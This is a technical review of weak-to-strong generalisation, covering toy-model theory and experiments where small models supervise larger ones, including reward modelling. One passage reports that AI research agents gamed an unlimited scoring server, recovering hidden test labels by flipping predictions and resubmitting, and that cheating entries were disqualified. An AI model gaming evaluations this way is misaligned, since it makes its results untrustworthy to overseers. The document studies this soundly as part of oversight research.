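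Unlike Oh and colleagues' student, the pretrained student does not need overlap examples to learn the hard signal, because pretraining has supplied the hard direction and the teacher supplies the easy one. However, the teacher's predictions depend very little on the hard direction, so a student that fitted them perfectly would have to ignore it as well. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training can make the student forget the hard direction, but they do not work out how much training would do this.

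The theorem covers only the alignment of the first layer. For the student to predict more accurately than the teacher, its output layer would also have to use h correctly, and the teacher's labels contain almost no information about how to do that.

### When a random start fails

Yao and colleagues examine what happens without such a head start. Their target, y = f(v·x), depends on a single direction v. The function f has no overall slope or curvature, and in their main simulations it is f(z) = z³ − 3z. The student is also a direction, w. The *overlap* w·v is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

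In d dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with the truth, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The training data pull the student towards the truth, but the strength of this pull depends on the overlap it already has. If the simplest trend in the target has degree k, the pull is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1:

| Simplest trend in the target | Pull at an overlap of 0.01 | Pull at an overlap of 0.5 |
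|---|---|---|
| Slope (k = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature (k = 2) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

When k is 3 or more, the initial pull is too weak to overcome the noise in individual examples. Yao and colleagues show this by adapting a 2025 theorem by Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen. Suppose the number of examples is proportional to d and the student uses each one once. As d grows, a randomly initialised student ends up practically no closer to the truth than it began, even if all its labels are true. The ceiling is then below the teacher's performance, so there is no gap to recover.

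They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the truth, the student starts in a region where the pull is strong. At a distance r from the truth, the net pull is at least

μr² − φr,

where μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student and φ measures the bias in the teacher's labels. This is positive as long as r is greater than φ/μ. The student can therefore keep improving until it gets roughly that close, when the teacher's bias may stop its progress.

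The resulting theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its teacher only if it also starts out closer. A teacher inside the favourable region must be within φ/μ of the truth, and the theorem's bound on the student's distance is never that small. If the teacher is outside the region, a student that starts inside is already closer to the truth than the teacher. The teacher's pseudo-labels are still essential for choosing between a direction and its opposite, which principal component analysis cannot distinguish. For three example functions, the proof also requires the student to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, although simulations suggest that about 50 degrees can be close enough.

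In one of those simulations, the teacher had an overlap of 0.5 with the truth. A student that started at 0.1 never beat the teacher in 2,000 steps. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 were already ahead of the teacher. They improved quickly, levelled off and then slowly drifted back towards its level. Another simulation is better evidence that the labels themselves can help, because a student that started further from the truth than its teacher still overtook it when the step size was between about 0.0001 and 0.001. With steps larger than about 0.01, every student failed, however good its start.

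### Why XOR escapes the failure result

The XOR rule is a function of degree two:

x₁ · x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

From the centre of the square, the value rises in both directions along one diagonal and falls in both directions along the other. The rises on opposite sides cancel in the slope, so a linear teacher cannot use them, but they add up to a curvature. XOR therefore has k = 2, while the failure theorem requires k to be at least 3. The theorem also assumes that the target depends on one direction, and XOR depends on two.

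Curvature makes a random start workable because the pull is proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows by a roughly constant percentage per step. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes fewer than six doublings. When k is 3, the percentage growth per step is proportional to the overlap, so it is 50 times smaller at 0.01 than at 0.5.

The difference in the amount of data is even larger. According to earlier results that Awano and Suzuki summarise in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, standard one-pass training needs about d examples when k is 2 and about d^(k−1) when k is larger, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 dimensions, it needs roughly 10,000 examples for k = 2 and 100 million for k = 3. Glasgow's theorem on learning XOR fits this pattern. Because of the logarithms, the number of examples for k = 2 must grow slightly faster than d.

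Oh and colleagues' hard signals have the same symmetry as XOR, so their student can also learn them from random initialisation. XOR is hard by Moniri and Hassani's definition, which includes every target without a slope, but not hard enough for Yao and colleagues' theorem to apply. Experiments on XOR clusters can therefore show how a student learns a moderately hard skill from flawed labels, but not whether flawed labels would be enough for a skill that the student could not learn from scratch even with true labels.

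The failure also depends on how the student trains. According to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), the limit set by k applies to training that uses each example once, and reusing examples can avoid it. Transforming the labels can also help. For example, the square of z³ − 3z has an overall curvature, so a student trained on squared labels would face a target with k = 2. Yao and colleagues' theorem rules out one standard method, but other methods might succeed without pretraining.

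### Language models partway through pretraining

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a language model saved at intervals during pretraining. Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models with about 7 billion weights each, as students. The teachers were models from the same families with about 1 billion weights. The task was to choose the better of two responses to a user, judged by helpfulness in one dataset and by harmlessness in the other. Each student trained once on 4,000 examples with pseudo-labels, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

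The pattern was similar for both model families and both datasets. Early checkpoints made poor students, later ones did better, and accuracy eventually fluctuated around a plateau. The first 15 Pythia checkpoints essentially failed to outperform their teacher, but they cover only about the first 3% of pretraining because Pythia's early checkpoints are close together.

The researchers then tried to predict how well a checkpoint would do as a student. One predictor was the accuracy of a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts a feature from a model's *activations* (the numbers the model computes internally). The other was the checkpoint's ordinary evaluation loss. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each predictor accounts for.

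| Students | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Probe accuracy was clearly the better predictor in three cases out of four. This is not very surprising, because Yao and colleagues describe the students as frozen networks with a linear output layer. Such a student is a linear classifier of the model's activations, much like the probe, except that it trains on the teacher's labels.

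These results are good evidence that a large network needs some pretraining before it can benefit from a small model's labels on these tasks, but weaker evidence about why. An early checkpoint has about seven times as many weights as its teacher but may be less capable, since it has barely begun to learn the language. It might fail because it cannot learn the task even from true labels, or because it can but copies the teacher's mistakes. Comparing each checkpoint with the same checkpoint trained on true labels would separate these possibilities, but the published curves show only student and teacher. The study also leaves out mathematics and programming, which Yao and colleagues suggest for later work.

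### Eliciting a feature the student half knows

Moniri and Hassani's student starts with weights along the exact hard direction. Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining provides less precise information. In their model, the true reward sums contributions from several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in a space of d dimensions. For each task, pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller space of s dimensions that contains the right direction, but has not identified the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that has already learned one of the tasks well.

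The student generates its own training inputs, almost all of them within the smaller space for that task, and the teacher scores them. The student then trains on a transformed version of the scores, which lowers k to 2. By the main theorem, a constant fraction of the student's units for the task line up closely with the right direction after about s^1.5 examples, ignoring logarithms. The number of examples depends on s and not on d, so the student benefits from having narrowed the search. The benefit is partial because a few inputs fall outside the smaller space. If none did, about s examples could be enough.

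One simulation used d = 1,024 and s = 128. Here s^1.5 is about 1,450, which is more than d, so the formula predicts no advantage over searching the whole space with k = 2. Target units that started with enough overlap and suitable signs reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. When the researchers trained the same student on true labels, with inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions and no transformation, its units for the task had still not converged after 20 million steps.

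The comparison run also damaged the student's skill at a related task. A second group of units, which handled that task, drifted until their alignment with the first task's direction was about 0.8. With the teacher's labels, these units stayed almost perfectly aligned with their own direction. The two runs used different inputs and treated the labels differently, so the result does not show that a teacher's labels are better than true ones. Awano and Suzuki expect that other ways of training on true labels could avoid the forgetting.

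The theorem guarantees alignment only up to a limit set by the teacher's errors, so it does not establish that the student outperforms the teacher on the teacher's own task. Awano and Suzuki count the result as weak-to-strong generalisation because the student learns that task while keeping other skills that the teacher never had. Their analysis leaves out the output layer. Training that layer on the teacher's scores would push the output weights for the other tasks towards zero, so the student could keep its features for those tasks but stop using them.

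### XORs inside a language model

Pretraining may also change whether XOR is a hard signal. Researchers in 2024 looked for XORs in the activations of the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were short statements about the locations of cities. Half were negated, and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe could identify, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, the statements that either began with "Alice:" or were negated, but not both. Other pairs of features gave similar results, even though the model had no obvious use for such combinations.

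A linear classifier can compute an XOR if the activations contain one suitable extra number. When a and b are each 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2 · (a AND b),

so it is enough for the model to keep track of when both are true.

Researchers disagreed about why a model would represent combinations it does not seem to need. The simplest explanation is chance, since a network with many nonlinear layers mixes its inputs in a huge number of ways, and XORs can become readable even in small networks with random weights. A test on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights counted against this explanation for that model. Another proposal was interference, in which the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present and a probe can detect the difference. Others suggested that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with "both are true", or that it computes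 a wide range of combinations early on that later layers might use.

The XORs were much less prominent than the features they combined. Negation and the speaker's name appeared along the first and third main directions of variation in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. This fits the idea that the XORs are by-products, because a model that relied on an XOR would probably represent it more strongly.

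It is unclear how common representations of XOR are. In an attempt with a different model and a set of product reviews, probes read the individual features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. A linear rule can reach 75% without any representation of XOR. Probes rarely exceeded that figure in Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million weights.

If a student's activations contain the relevant XOR, it can learn the rule by adjusting its output layer, so a signal that is hard to learn in the toy task becomes fairly easy. The toy teacher's limitation may also disappear, since a pretrained teacher could have readable XORs too. Readable XORs would not necessarily help the student correct the teacher's mistakes, because each extra combination it can read is another rule that might match those mistakes. Because the XORs are faint, gradient descent would probably also learn them more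 slowly than the prominent features.

### How far pretraining is necessary

Researchers who obtain gains without pretraining and those who consider it decisive are mostly making claims about different things. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a larger network can outperform its teacher without prior knowledge, and Moniri and Hassani conclude that the effect is not unique to complex language models. Yao and colleagues, writing about language models, argue that several other theories depend indirectly on pretraining. For example, Charikar and colleagues' bound requires a student that can represent the true function. If only the student's output layer is trained, its frozen features must already be good enough to do this, and a language model gets such features from pretraining. Their point is fair for language models, but a well-chosen architecture could meet the same requirement in other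 settings.

Moniri and Hassani combine both sources of improvement in a linear model. Teacher and student are regressions with a penalty on large weights. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits some of the noise in its labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. The student cannot improve on the teacher this way if the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value.

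A pretrained student can do better because its penalty is lighter along one direction that it learned earlier. Let ζ be the alignment of this direction with the truth, from 0 to 1. Then

student's error − teacher's error = D − ζ² · P,

where D is the difference that would remain without pretraining and P, which is never negative, is the most that pretraining can contribute.

The next table applies their formulas to a case with 500 inputs, 2,000 examples for each model and a noise variance of 1. The teacher's penalty is 0.25, the best possible for it, and the student's is 1. Errors are squared errors above the label noise. The teacher's error is 0.24.

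| Alignment of the pretrained direction (ζ) | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

At this penalty, the student outperforms the teacher only if ζ is above about 0.79, so a little relevant pretraining is not enough. Even perfect alignment leaves an error of 0.10. More than half of that error arises because the teacher's predictions are too small along the right direction. The same shrinkage limits the students studied by Medvedev and colleagues.

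## Experiments with language models

With language models, researchers have to measure a student's error instead of calculating it, and the results depend heavily on the task, the models and the training method.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues made the first large set of measurements, using pretrained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The experiments covered:

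- 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions;
- chess puzzles, in which the model had to give the best next move;
- *reward modelling*, in which the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater preferred. Developers use reward models to score an assistant's outputs during training.

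| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls | Intermediate teachers |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement | Extra pretraining on similar conversations |

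Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but their teachers' labels did not always help. Some chess students with very weak teachers did worse than the same pretrained model without any training on puzzles. PGR does not measure this, because it compares the student with its teacher and not with the pretrained model.

The low scores on reward modelling are the most worrying because it is the task closest to how developers steer their models. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent people's preferences prominently enough for weak labels to bring them out. To test this, they first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, good and bad, with the ratings removed. This raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

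In a chain of models, the smallest taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on up to the final student. The chain improved PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on language tasks came from a change to the training labels. Ordinary training pulls the student towards the teacher's probability for each answer. The *confidence loss* pulls it towards a mixture:

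target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's current answer

The student's current answer is its own probability, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which is closer to the student's answer of "yes" than to "no". The researchers raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels dominated at the start. The final value of α was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

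With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made smaller students slightly worse. It reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it can help only if those predictions are usually right when they differ from the teacher's. The researchers also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which works only if a developer knows how common each answer is.

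### When students start to copy mistakes

Under ordinary training, students commonly copied their teachers' mistakes, and the confidence loss reduced this. Students' rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must be repeating at least half of the teacher's mistakes.

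Students copied more of their teachers' errors as training went on. On reward modelling, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then declined well before they had seen all the data once, while students only slightly larger typically kept improving. The students that declined could not have been memorising repeated examples, so they were probably learning the pattern in their teachers' errors. Yao and colleagues give the same explanation for the slow decline in their simulations.

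On language tasks, stopping at the best moment, as judged by true labels, gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end and about 0.10 higher than stopping according to agreement with held-out pseudo-labels. On reward modelling, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by only about 0.05.

The best time to stop training also depended on the kind of error in the labels. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest texts, students learned these errors much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. With randomly flipped labels, students often improved throughout training.

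Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data.

### Mixed results with open models

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 0.5B, with about half a billion weights, supervised Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion. EleutherAI scored the models by the area under the ROC curve rather than by accuracy. This area is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly. On all the other 21, the student outperformed its teacher.

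Attempts to improve on ordinary training were mostly unsuccessful. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice without consistent gain. It also trained simple classifiers on the pretrained student's activations and used them either to replace the pseudo-labels or to remove the 10% they disagreed with most. Both approaches did worse than ordinary training on many datasets.

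The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, the confidence loss would win at least that often only about 1% of the time. However, its advantage was not significant in tests that account for the size of the differences (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). EleutherAI also tried two other modified losses, which made it more likely that at least one would do well by chance. The group estimated that Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at similar model sizes, so the result does not contradict their findings for much larger students.

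EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That may be true of the language datasets, but reward modelling leaves more room for improvement. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others. The next table shows their results with a Llama teacher of about 1 billion weights and a student of about 8 billion, both trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset about the helpfulness of responses. Each number is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

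| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | +8.1 | +7.6 |
| Early stopping | +2.5 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| Penalty for changing the pretrained activations | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

The confidence loss was much better than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, but someone who tested only on HelpSteer3 would have rejected it. Early stopping helped on all three. The penalty in the last row, Le and colleagues' own method, did best overall here but not in every setting. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, it left the student 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

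Weak labels may not be the main reason for poor results on unfamiliar data. Students with ordinary training averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling on other datasets, compared with 1.0 on their own. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points to weak supervision, so most of the shortfall would remain with true labels.

In an extreme example of how PGR can mislead, one of their students had a PGR of 1,537.5%. The other scores in the same setting imply that the teacher and ceiling were less than a tenth of a point apart, so the student gained only about 1.2 points. It also did slightly worse than its teacher on another dataset.

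### From 0.23 to 0.97

The highest PGR on chat preferences comes from a study Anthropic published in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it in detail. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many weights. The main task was to choose the better of two chat responses, and the test examples came from the training datasets and two others.

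Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. In five days (800 hours of combined agent time), they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents were free to train the student on more than pseudo-labels, and many of their methods also used the student's own pretrained judgements. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations without using labels for a direction that might separate better responses from worse ones. It gave more weight to examples on which this direction agreed with the teacher. It then adjusted the student so that its preference between two responses was confident and did not depend on their order. The headline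 score therefore measures how well a developer can combine weak labels with a student's existing knowledge, which is broader than weak-to-strong generalisation in the original sense.

Another successful method selected training data by a score that the agents called "overlap density", and reached a PGR of 0.75. The term comes from Shin, Cooper and Sala's work, but the agents' version did not directly test whether an example contained both an easy and a hard signal. It converted each example into an embedding from the frozen student and combined these measures:

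- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, could predict the teacher's label from the embedding;
- how many of the nearest examples had the same label from the teacher;
- how close those nearest examples were;
- how near the teacher was to a moderate level of confidence, about 89% in its chosen answer.

The student then trained on the half of the data with the highest scores, balanced between the two labels. This favours labels that fit the student's internal representation of the data. It would remove many isolated mistakes but could keep a systematic one, such as teacher C's mislabelled cluster, if those labels scored highly.

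### What unlimited scoring does to the result

The agents could not see the true labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the test set. This made the test set part of the development process. Some agents trained many copies of a student from different random starts, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

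Repeated scoring raises the best result even when the method does not improve. If a method's measured PGR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 independent runs will score about 0.25 above the method's average. Some of that advantage may come from a better student, but the rest is luck on those test examples and would disappear on new ones.

Agents also used the server to recover individual true labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting the answers and checking whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

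The 0.97 is therefore the best score after a long search with feedback from the test set, and the same method would probably score lower on fresh data. The comparison with 0.23 is also uneven, because the two researchers presumably tried far fewer variations. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss as luck, and the best method also worked on datasets the agents had not used to develop it. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was twice the best result from the tuned earlier methods. The researchers could adjust the method's settings for the new tasks but not change the method itself. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

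In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept their agents further from the test data by using a separate evaluator that isolated the held-out data. The agents worked on reducing failures such as deception, not on learning from a weak teacher. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so methods that agents find on small models sometimes transfer.

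### Why one method failed on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about the helpfulness of chat responses. The method, EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. Its best version on Sonnet 4 improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

EM Posterior first prompts the untrained student to judge which of two responses is better, varying the wording and showing the responses in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines the student's and teacher's judgements with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The student trains on the resulting labels, and its new predictions help correct the labels again.

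A simplified calculation shows what the method needs. Suppose the teacher prefers response A and is right 70% of the time on examples like this one. The student gives B a probability of 80%. The odds of A to B are then

(0.2 × 0.7) : (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 : 0.24,

which gives A a probability of about 37%, so the method changes the label to B. If the student gives B only 51%, A comes out at about 69% and the teacher's label stands.

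According to Wen and colleagues, Sonnet 4 was in a position like the second one. The preferences they obtained from the base model were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect the problem was how they asked, because they tested only a forced choice in which the model answered "A" or "B" immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. They did not try the other methods, so the result does not show that those would fail at production scale, but none has yet passed a test at that scale.

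### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to estimate which pseudo-labels are correct and discard the rest. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a small neural network that takes the teacher's activations at the end of each answer as input. The network first trains on examples with true labels to predict whether the teacher is right. It then scores the teacher's answers on new examples, and the student trains on those with the highest scores.

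The filter can select mostly correct labels even when the teacher is poor. In chess, a small Qwen teacher solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that passed the filter matched the dataset's answers. The table shows accuracy in percent. Every column after the untrained student's uses the same number of training examples.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random pseudo-labels | Trusted pseudo-labels | True labels |
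|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a student's gain over its accuracy before training as a fraction of the gain from true labels, rather than using PGR. The two measures differ widely in the first row, where random pseudo-labels raise the OLMo student's accuracy by only 0.9 of the 7.4 points that true labels add, or 12%. Its PGR would be 0.83, because the student was already far ahead of its teacher before training. Even the untrained student would have a PGR of 0.81. With trusted labels, the two measures nearly agree,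 at 96% and 0.99.

In the last row, the student trained on trusted labels does better than the one trained on true labels. The filter picks easier puzzles, and the chess program Stockfish rates some moves the dataset marks as wrong as stronger than the official answers. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the student still reached 43.6%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the choice of puzzles, and the 39.9% for true labels on random puzzles is not really a ceiling.

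A chain of models helped, as in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments. Passing labels from one Qwen model to the next, with filtering at each step, raised the final student's accuracy from 44.1% to 48.2%. Without filtering, its accuracy was only 39.1%.

The main drawback is that the filter needs true labels. For knowledge and mathematics, these came from different datasets with the same kind of question, such as easier mathematics problems. For chess, they came from the same collection of puzzles. The filter became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer could use it where people can check easier versions of a task, if the signs of a wrong answer are similar on the harder versions. *Trust Functions* tests this on mathematics, but no experiment can confirm it for questions that nobody can answer.

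The same problem arises when a developer has several weak teachers to choose from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) examines when a developer can decide how to combine the teachers for a particular student using only unlabelled data, and how many true labels the developer needs otherwise.

### How these experiments differ from human supervision

All these experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, but a future student might find human errors easier to copy. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to each question revealing the teacher's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. If a future student can predict human raters' answers almost as easily, the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes could reverse under human supervision.

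In a second test, which did not rely on telling the student the answer, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations for science questions from SciQ. The teacher could use only some of the activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student gained little, but it improved substantially when the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones.

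They also worry that pretraining text may already contain the tasks, whereas a future model might acquire important skills through trial and error. As a partial check, they used image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures and never trained on classification. The teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. Training a linear output layer on its labels gave one student 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and another 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs were about 0.58 and 0.42, so a student can outperform its teacher without having seen the task in pretraining. But these students had already learned useful features from ordinary pictures, and a model might not have such features for a skill beyond human ability.

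Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a stand-in for what developers want from a reward model. Burns and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an assistant. An assistant in training may learn to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and such responses may be rare in a test set. Le and colleagues went slightly further by having their reward models choose the best of four responses. Their own method improved the choices, but they left training an assistant to later work.

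Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy more directly by having third-graders, who are about eight years old, supervise the strongest models. Adults could still check the answers, and the children's mistakes would be human.

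## Do predictions from toy tasks hold for language models?

Researchers have compared at least four ideas from toy models with the behaviour of larger, trained models, and some of these comparisons are much stricter than others. Resemblances between a toy model and an experiment are easy to find once the result is known. A theory gets stronger support if it predicted the direction of an effect in advance, and stronger support still if it predicted the size.

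### More overlap, more gain

Oh and colleagues' student learns the hard signal from examples that also contain an easy signal, so its gain should grow with the share of such examples. Shin, Cooper and Sala had already predicted this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, where they call this share a dataset's *overlap density*.

One of their tests used synthetic data with 20 easy and 20 hard coordinates. Teacher and student were both linear classifiers, and the researchers made the teacher weak by setting its hard coordinates to zero. A linear model could use the hard signal once it had access to it, so the signal was not XOR-like. As the number of overlap examples grew, the student improved most on hard-only examples, where the teacher could only guess. Because the student trained only on overlap examples, more overlap also meant more training data. However, adding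 easy-only or hard-only examples instead did not produce the gain, so the amount of data cannot fully explain it.

The theory behind the test extends Lang and colleagues' theorem on expansion. Its bound depends on how many mislabelled hard-only examples have correctly labelled overlap examples as neighbours. Overlap density does not appear in the bound, so the theory predicts the direction of the density's effect but not the exact relationship.

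### Finding overlap without labelled signals

Real datasets do not come with a list of easy and hard signals. Shin and colleagues therefore estimate which examples contain both, in two steps:

1. They look for a threshold that separates examples on which the teacher is confident from those on which it is not. Examples below the threshold count as hard-only, because a teacher that finds no easy signal should be unsure.
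2. They compare each remaining example with the hard-only ones by taking the inner product of their representations, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Examples with a large product, positive or negative, count as overlap, and the rest count as easy-only.

Suppose there is one easy and one hard coordinate, and a hard-only example lies at (0, 2). Its inner product is 0 with an easy-only example at (3, 0) and 4 with an overlap example at (3, 2). With more noise or more dimensions, easy-only and overlap examples become harder to tell apart.

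Either step can fail on real text. A teacher may have low confidence because a question is ambiguous, or high confidence in a wrong answer because it follows a misleading shortcut. Two texts may have a large inner product because they share a topic rather than a hard signal.

In the main test on language models, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised a linear classifier trained on the representations of Llama 3 8B. For each of 19 datasets, the researchers built fixed-size training sets in which the share of detected overlap ranged from 0 to 100%. The classifier's accuracy generally rose with that share, and on some datasets it approached the ceiling.

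The improvement was in the predicted direction, but cleaner labels could also explain it. By construction, the teacher is confident about every detected overlap example, and confident answers are usually more accurate. The examples they replace are often ones on which the teacher was unsure. In a dataset of human preferences between an assistant's responses, the teacher was unsure about 2,729 of the 3,025 examples outside the overlap group, or 90%. Comparing overlap examples with easy-only ones, on which the teacher is also confident, would help separate the two explanations. The synthetic tests include such a comparison.

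Failures are also hard to use as evidence against the theory. When a student gains little, Shin and colleagues attribute this to too few overlap examples or to a noisy detector. Without an independent way to count overlap examples, nobody can tell whether one of these is the cause or the mechanism is absent.

They also used the detector to choose between sources of data. At each step, their algorithm scores every source by its estimated overlap, plus a bonus if it has rarely been sampled, and samples from the source with the highest score. For the language-model test, they split each dataset into one source with 90% detected overlap and another with 10%. The algorithm did better than random sampling on Amazon product reviews and on DREAM, a dataset of questions about dialogues. This test was easier than a real choice between sources, because they used the same detector to create the sources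 and to estimate their overlap.

Detection errors can also undo the benefit. In synthetic tests, students learned much less efficiently when hard-only examples were mistakenly included in the overlap group, because the labels on those examples are close to random. Easy-only examples did little harm until they made up 30% or more of the group, at which point students relied too heavily on the easy signal.

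Oh and colleagues' theory would allow a stricter test. When pseudo-labels are scarce, halving the share of overlap examples should quadruple the number of pseudo-labels the student needs. No published study appears to have checked this on a language model, and a test would first need a more reliable way to measure overlap.

### Too many pseudo-labels

Several students in toy tasks lose their advantage when the teacher labels too much data. The linear student studied by Zeinalpour and Najafi, for example, gains only from an intermediate amount. Zeinalpour and Najafi see the same pattern in the experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), and call it the first evidence of the pattern at the scale of language models.

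*Distillation* means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), usually to make a small model behave like a large one. Busbridge and colleagues used it for pretraining. At each point in a text, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) instead of predicting the token that actually came next. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, and some students were larger than their teachers.

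The researchers scored each model by its *cross-entropy* on real text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Some students outperformed their teachers. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that this advantage shrank towards zero as the teacher labelled more text, even when the student was much larger.

The setting resembles the toy models in that the student starts from random weights, learns only from the teacher, and trains on text the teacher has not seen. But the linear student of equal capacity becomes an exact copy of its teacher once it has as many pseudo-labels as coefficients, and the language models have no obvious equivalent of that threshold. They are not linear, most of them saw each piece of text only once, and a single pseudo-label contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

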